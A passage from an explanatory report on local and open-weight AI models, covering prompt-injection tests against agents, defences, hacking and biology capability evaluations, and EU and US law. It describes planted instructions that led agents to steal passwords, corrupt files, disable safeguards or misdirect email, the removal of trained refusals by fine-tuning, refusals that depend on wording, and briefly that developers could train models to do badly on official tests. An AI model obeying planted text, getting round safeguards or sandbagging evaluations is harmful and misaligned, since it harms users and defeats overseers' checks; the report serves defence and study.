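Without the rule, the two small models did about as badly as GPT-6 Luna, a closed model. They differed more clearly with the rule, which fully protected the closed models but not the small ones. Brooker separately tested seven open models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, with cruder attacks. These succeeded between 53% and 64% of the time, with no trend by size.

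Results for a single model also depend heavily on the test. *RAISED* (2026) describes attack success rates against undefended Qwen3.8-27B as already low on two standard agent tests. This is hard to reconcile with Brooker's figures unless the style of the attack matters a great deal.

A warning in the system prompt is worth adding, but an ordinary program is more dependable when it can do the same job. Brooker had a program work out the minimum hazard level from the code and add it to the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B then understated none of the 40 hazards, and gpt-oss-20b understated two. If the program also corrects the final answer, no understatements can remain.

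A weak filter can make a model miss more attacks. Brooker's program also searched the free text for suspicious phrases and reported "no conflict" when it found none. Qwen3.8-27B flagged only 11 of the 40 notices whose attacks the search missed, compared with 23 under the rule alone. A filter that finds nothing suspicious should therefore leave the prompt unchanged.

### Agents that can delete or send things

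Hidden instructions do more harm when the model can act on them. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a command line inside a sealed test environment and planted instructions in files and program output. The attacks were designed, for example, to steal passwords, corrupt files or switch off safeguards.

The seven open models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, carried out an average of 20% of the attacks, compared with 19% for the twelve closed models. Larger models carried out fewer attacks in the Llama and Gemma families, but Qwen2.5 32B carried out more (26%) than Qwen2.5 14B (21%). GPT-5 carried out 26%, often while also completing the user's task, so a completed task doesn't show that the attack failed.

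*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training affected its vulnerability more than its capability did.

A weak model is sometimes safer only because it misses text that an attacker has planted. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), one set of attacks succeeded 31% of the time against OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model and 66% of the time against GPT-5.2. The paper attributes the lower rate to the open model's limited context, which made it overlook the planted text. The most successful attacks included redirecting confidential email to the wrong person.

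Some defences work better than others. Nguyen and colleagues tested several on a set of tasks where attacks usually worked. Adding explicit warnings to the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58% to 14%, while separate models meant to detect harmful text cut it only to 44%. The warnings also lowered Gemma 3 12B's task completion by 17 percentage points. In *CapLite* (2026), a simpler defence that repeats the user's request still let 13% of attacks through across eight models.

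Limiting an agent's permissions is safer than trying to make the model resist every attack. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that reads outside text, can access private files and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft. An agent that sorts email, for example, can write drafts for its owner to send.

These tests measure attacks, but an agent can also delete the wrong folder by accident. An agent stuck in a loop like those Ellis described could repeat the mistake. The agent should work on a copy of the files, with a backup it can't access. Deleting or sending anything important should require the user's approval.

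### Confident errors in medical, legal and coding work

The privacy reasons for using a local model are strongest for medical records, contracts and unpublished code. A wrong answer about any of these can also do serious harm, and small models seldom express uncertainty when they can't answer correctly.

In one part of Brooker's study, nearly all the prompts asked about an airport but supplied notices only for a different one, so the right answer was that there was no information. Even with no planted text, gpt-oss-20b called the airport normal 95% of the time, and the older Qwen3-32B did so 87% of the time. Each of four closed models did so at most 1% of the time. The same mistake with a patient's file could turn a missing allergy record into "no allergies", though this result doesn't show how either model would handle such a file.

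A program can prevent some of these errors by checking that the documents concern the right patient or contract before passing them to the model. For legal work, the user should read the cited clause or case. Tests catch many coding mistakes, but the user should still look up any unfamiliar package before installing it, because someone could have published harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. The user should always check a drug dose against a medical reference or with a pharmacist, however confident the answer sounds.

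### A careful set-up at Caktus

Caktus, an American software consultancy, uses these precautions together. Some of its clients don't allow cloud AI at all, and the firm wants to keep client code and data under its own control (McNulty and Copeland, 2026, *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*).

The company runs two models on one workstation. Staff use Qwen3.8-27B, which runs at 8 bits on a 96 GB professional card, for planning and long sessions. For everyday work they use the borderline Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs at about 4.5 bits on a 32 GB RTX 5090.

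Staff laptops reach the models only through a private network run with Tailscale, so there is no public address for a scanner to find. Agents with unrestricted permissions run only in isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own files. They never run where they could reach client code, client data or the systems that run live websites, so an agent taken over by a hidden instruction should have access to little worth stealing.

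Caktus also uses chat templates corrected by an outside developer, but locks each model to a specific template version. Later changes to a template, whether a mistake or an attack, can't reach its machines unnoticed.

This is the company's own description, not an independent security test. The set-up does nothing about wrong answers, and agents with narrower permissions may still read planted text while working on client code. But someone with one gaming PC can apply the main ideas by keeping the model server private and running the agent in a virtual machine that has no shared folders and holds only a copy of the current project.

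### Checklist

The most important steps come first.

1. Keep the model server closed to the internet, and check it from another network.
2. Run agents in a virtual machine, away from private files and passwords. Keep a backup they can't reach.
3. Require approval before an agent sends, deletes, buys or publishes anything.
4. Check any answer that could affect health, money, legal rights or live software against a reliable source.
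5. Install security updates for the model server, Docker and the agent program.
6. Download models from the developer or a well-known maker of compressed copies, and keep a record of the exact version.
7. Add a rule to the system prompt that retrieved text is material to read, not instructions to follow.
8. Turn off cloud models and usage reporting if they aren't needed.

Someone who only chats with a model, without an agent or remote access, can skip the second and third steps. Checking important answers matters most for that person.

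## Misuse, oversight and the law when capable models can be downloaded

A local model can also harm people who never use it. The best evidence that open models help attackers concerns models far too large for a gaming card, and the main government tests of 2026 did not include small ones. Small models can write fraudulent messages and propaganda in bulk, but it is unclear how much harm this adds. Most new AI laws require little or nothing of the people who release or run small models.

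### What changes when weights are public

A company that hosts a model can look for signs of abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, points out that OpenAI has closed accounts that were using its models for cyberattacks, which makes offline models more attractive to attackers. With a downloaded model, nobody else sees the prompts, and the developer can't recall the copies. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a lasting and irreversible risk of misuse.

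Trained refusals are inconsistent even before anyone removes them or compression weakens them. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's tasks, unlike its questions, did not state a malicious purpose, so whether GLM-5.2 refuses seems to depend partly on how a request is worded, much as abstention does in small models.

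### OpenAI's worst-case study of 2025

Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and in hacking. They compared the results with the level of risk that OpenAI calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

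The trained model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, on all but one of the in-house biology tests, and led by one point on that one. It did about as well as o3 on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. The trained model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

The hacking training barely helped. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

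The study did not cover gpt-oss-20b, the version that fits on a gaming card. If the larger model stayed below High after this training, the smaller one very probably would have too. But that inference doesn't extend to small models released since. In 2026, Artificial Analysis rated the best models with fewer than 32 billion parameters about equal to GPT-5, which is newer than o3. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

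### Government tests of much larger open models

CAISI's July 2026 assessment used two hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how powerful an attack the model can build. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
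| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the closed models with some safeguards off to measure what they could do, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than these scores suggest. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

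AISI reached the same conclusion on 70 short tasks. It also tested models on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones should be harder to attack.

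In a third test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, the journalist Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that this comparison rests on one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. The paper takes the assessment as evidence that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help is no longer limited to a few closed models.

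None of these open models fits on a gaming card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre cards. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, or more than sixty 24 GB cards.

### Attacks reported in November 2026

Criminals are already using open models of some kind. In a blog post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers are using widely available hacking programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

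Some of the rise may come from closed models, since resellers offer illicit access to hosted models. Martin's article names six hacking programs but no models. An attacker who wants a capable open model can also rent one far larger than 35 billion parameters. The report is therefore good evidence that attackers value open models, but it doesn't show that they used small ones.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the hacking programs gave them no new abilities. These programs work faster and more thoroughly than a person, but they are easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

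### What a small model adds

Small models trail the best closed models by about a year on general tests. If the same gap held for hacking, the best small models of December 2026 would match closed models from late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far as GLM-5.2 in AISI's 32-step attack. They probably fall short of that, because a network attack is a long task with nobody checking each step, the kind of work small models do worst. OpenAI's trained model failed for similar reasons.

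However, mistakes are less of a problem for an attacker than for an ordinary user. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time and never recovers from an error would complete only 3% of its attempts. But if the attempts are independent, it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and each attempt on a home computer takes only time and electricity.

Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, makes a similar argument about mid-priced models. Quoted in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), he says cheaper models can overtake the leading ones because users can afford to give them more time. He says this didn't work half a year earlier, because an open model on a long task "would just get lost". Cheap attempts therefore help only once a model passes some minimum level of ability. XBOW's examples include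 GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show whether a 27-billion-parameter model has reached that level.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. That many tries may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system, because repeated attempts attract attention.

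Large open models are cheap enough to use that an attacker has little reason to choose a small one to save money. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both large open models, at the developers' advertised prices. The main attraction of running a model on home hardware is that no hosting company can see what it is doing.

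Small models are further limited in biology because they store fewer facts and usually guess at the rest. A novice may not realize that a laboratory step in a model's answer is made up, whereas a hacker can see whether an attack worked.

Fraud and propaganda don't require as capable a model. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, broke past campaigns down into the posts, emails, images and voice clips they required, then measured the computing needed to produce these with models below 30 billion parameters. For each campaign, a V100 (a data-centre card from 2017) or the chip in an Apple desktop computer could handle most of the estimated range.

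Hardware would do little to limit a propaganda campaign of 100,000 posts, the upper end of one of Puri's examples. At 50 tokens each, the posts come to 5 million tokens. An RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B could generate them in under three and a half hours at the 411 tokens per second that Knoop and Holtmann measured.

On whether the posts would persuade anyone, Puri cites Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found some 7-billion-parameter models as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size can carry out the campaigns. The paper's crime figures rarely identify the model involved, and its clearest case of real harm from a small model is an app that made fake nude pictures, not a language model. On this evidence, small language models probably add more to fraud and propaganda than to hacking or biology, where attackers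 can get better help elsewhere.

### What developers can do before release

The most durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder filter used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final training stage and restore the harmless ones.

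The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This largely failed, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool would undo some of the protection, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with such a tool could find the same information without the model. Every defence they tested failed against further training combined with relevant text in the prompt. They also trained their models on only 550 billion tokens, far fewer than current small models use, and multiple-choice questions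 measure the ability to cause harm imperfectly.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. A model may still be able to learn a fact after half the copies of it are removed.

Hacking is harder to filter because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so general progress between the two versions far outweighed the filter. The government tests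 from July are therefore already a poor guide to the best open models.

Developers can also test a model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did, because testing only the released version can be falsely reassuring. The Apertus developers, for example, had the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland test whether their new release could help with hacking. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model was of limited use to attackers, partly because it couldn't reliably produce the structured output that automated attacks need. More training could perhaps correct that weakness.

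Hostile fine-tuning covers such changes, but only those the testers think of. Wallace and colleagues say that more training data or better agent software might have made their model more dangerous. The method is also too expensive for most small developers. A developer who discovers a mistake after release can't withdraw the weights.

Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems before the weights are public. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about a week earlier. A week is enough time to warn defenders but hardly enough for them to act. A delay makes the model safer only if the developer is willing to change it or keep the weights private.

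### EU rules and compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The next table uses this formula to show how much text two small models would have to process to reach each legal threshold. It leaves out post-training.

| Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
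|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU rules for general-purpose models | 0.6 trillion tokens | 4.6 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁵ | EU rules for systemic risk | 62 trillion tokens | 463 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law | 617 trillion tokens | 4,630 trillion tokens |

Developers train current small models on trillions of tokens, so many pass the first threshold, 10²³ floating-point operations, which comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. Above it, a developer normally has to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the documentation duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Apache 2.0 should qualify, but a licence that forbids commercial use would not.

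The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the threshold. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

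People who run a model at home have few duties under the Act, which exempts purely personal use from its rules for users of AI systems. Fine-tuning a model doesn't normally make someone its legal provider, unless the fine-tuning uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training.

Puri argues that compute thresholds miss the danger from small models, since every model in the RAND study falls below the systemic-risk line. Lowering the line would not solve this, because the ordinary jobs Puri measured, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. Puri would rather base rules on what a model can do, but developers could train a model to do badly on the official tests.

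### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

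The revenue thresholds spare individuals, university groups and start-ups the cost of complying. They also mean that someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for hacking and publishes the result has no duties under the main provisions of these laws. Google and Alibaba earn far more than $500 million, but California's compute threshold excludes their small models. Fraud and unauthorized hacking remain crimes regardless of the tool, though investigators can't request records from a provider when the model runs locally.

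### The debate over open release

Researchers have some of the clearest reasons to support open release. Moon could trace overconfidence through each stage of post-training only because the developers published those stages. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study them. Even AISI, which warns about misuse, needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

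The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that low cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving American use of Chinese open models. It warns that this use is hard to track and that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect. Its proposals include building a competitive American open model, so it objects to dependence on China more than to open release. Firms such as Caktus also need local models for clients who don't allow cloud AI. Defenders can use local models to search confidential code for flaws and, like attackers, can make repeated attempts for little money.

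Supporters of limits on release stress that it is irreversible. Supporters of release often reply that one more model changes little. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss-120b, because another open model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. But every developer can make the same argument in turn, while open models as a group become steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues accept this objection and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning what a model can do regardless of its competitors.

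Supporters can also point out that attackers have other options, including the illegal resellers in the NCSC's report. But a provider that finds a resold account can cut it off, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. This is a better reason to delay the largest open models than the small ones. By the time models that run on a gaming card gain an ability, the best closed models have usually had it for about a year, and larger open models have often had it for months. Restricting only small models would therefore do little to prevent hacking. The case is stronger for asking developers of the most capable small models to filter dangerous biology from the training data and publish the results of tests after hostile fine-tuning. Time to prepare also helps only organizations that use it, and the attacks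 the NCSC described mostly succeeded through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.
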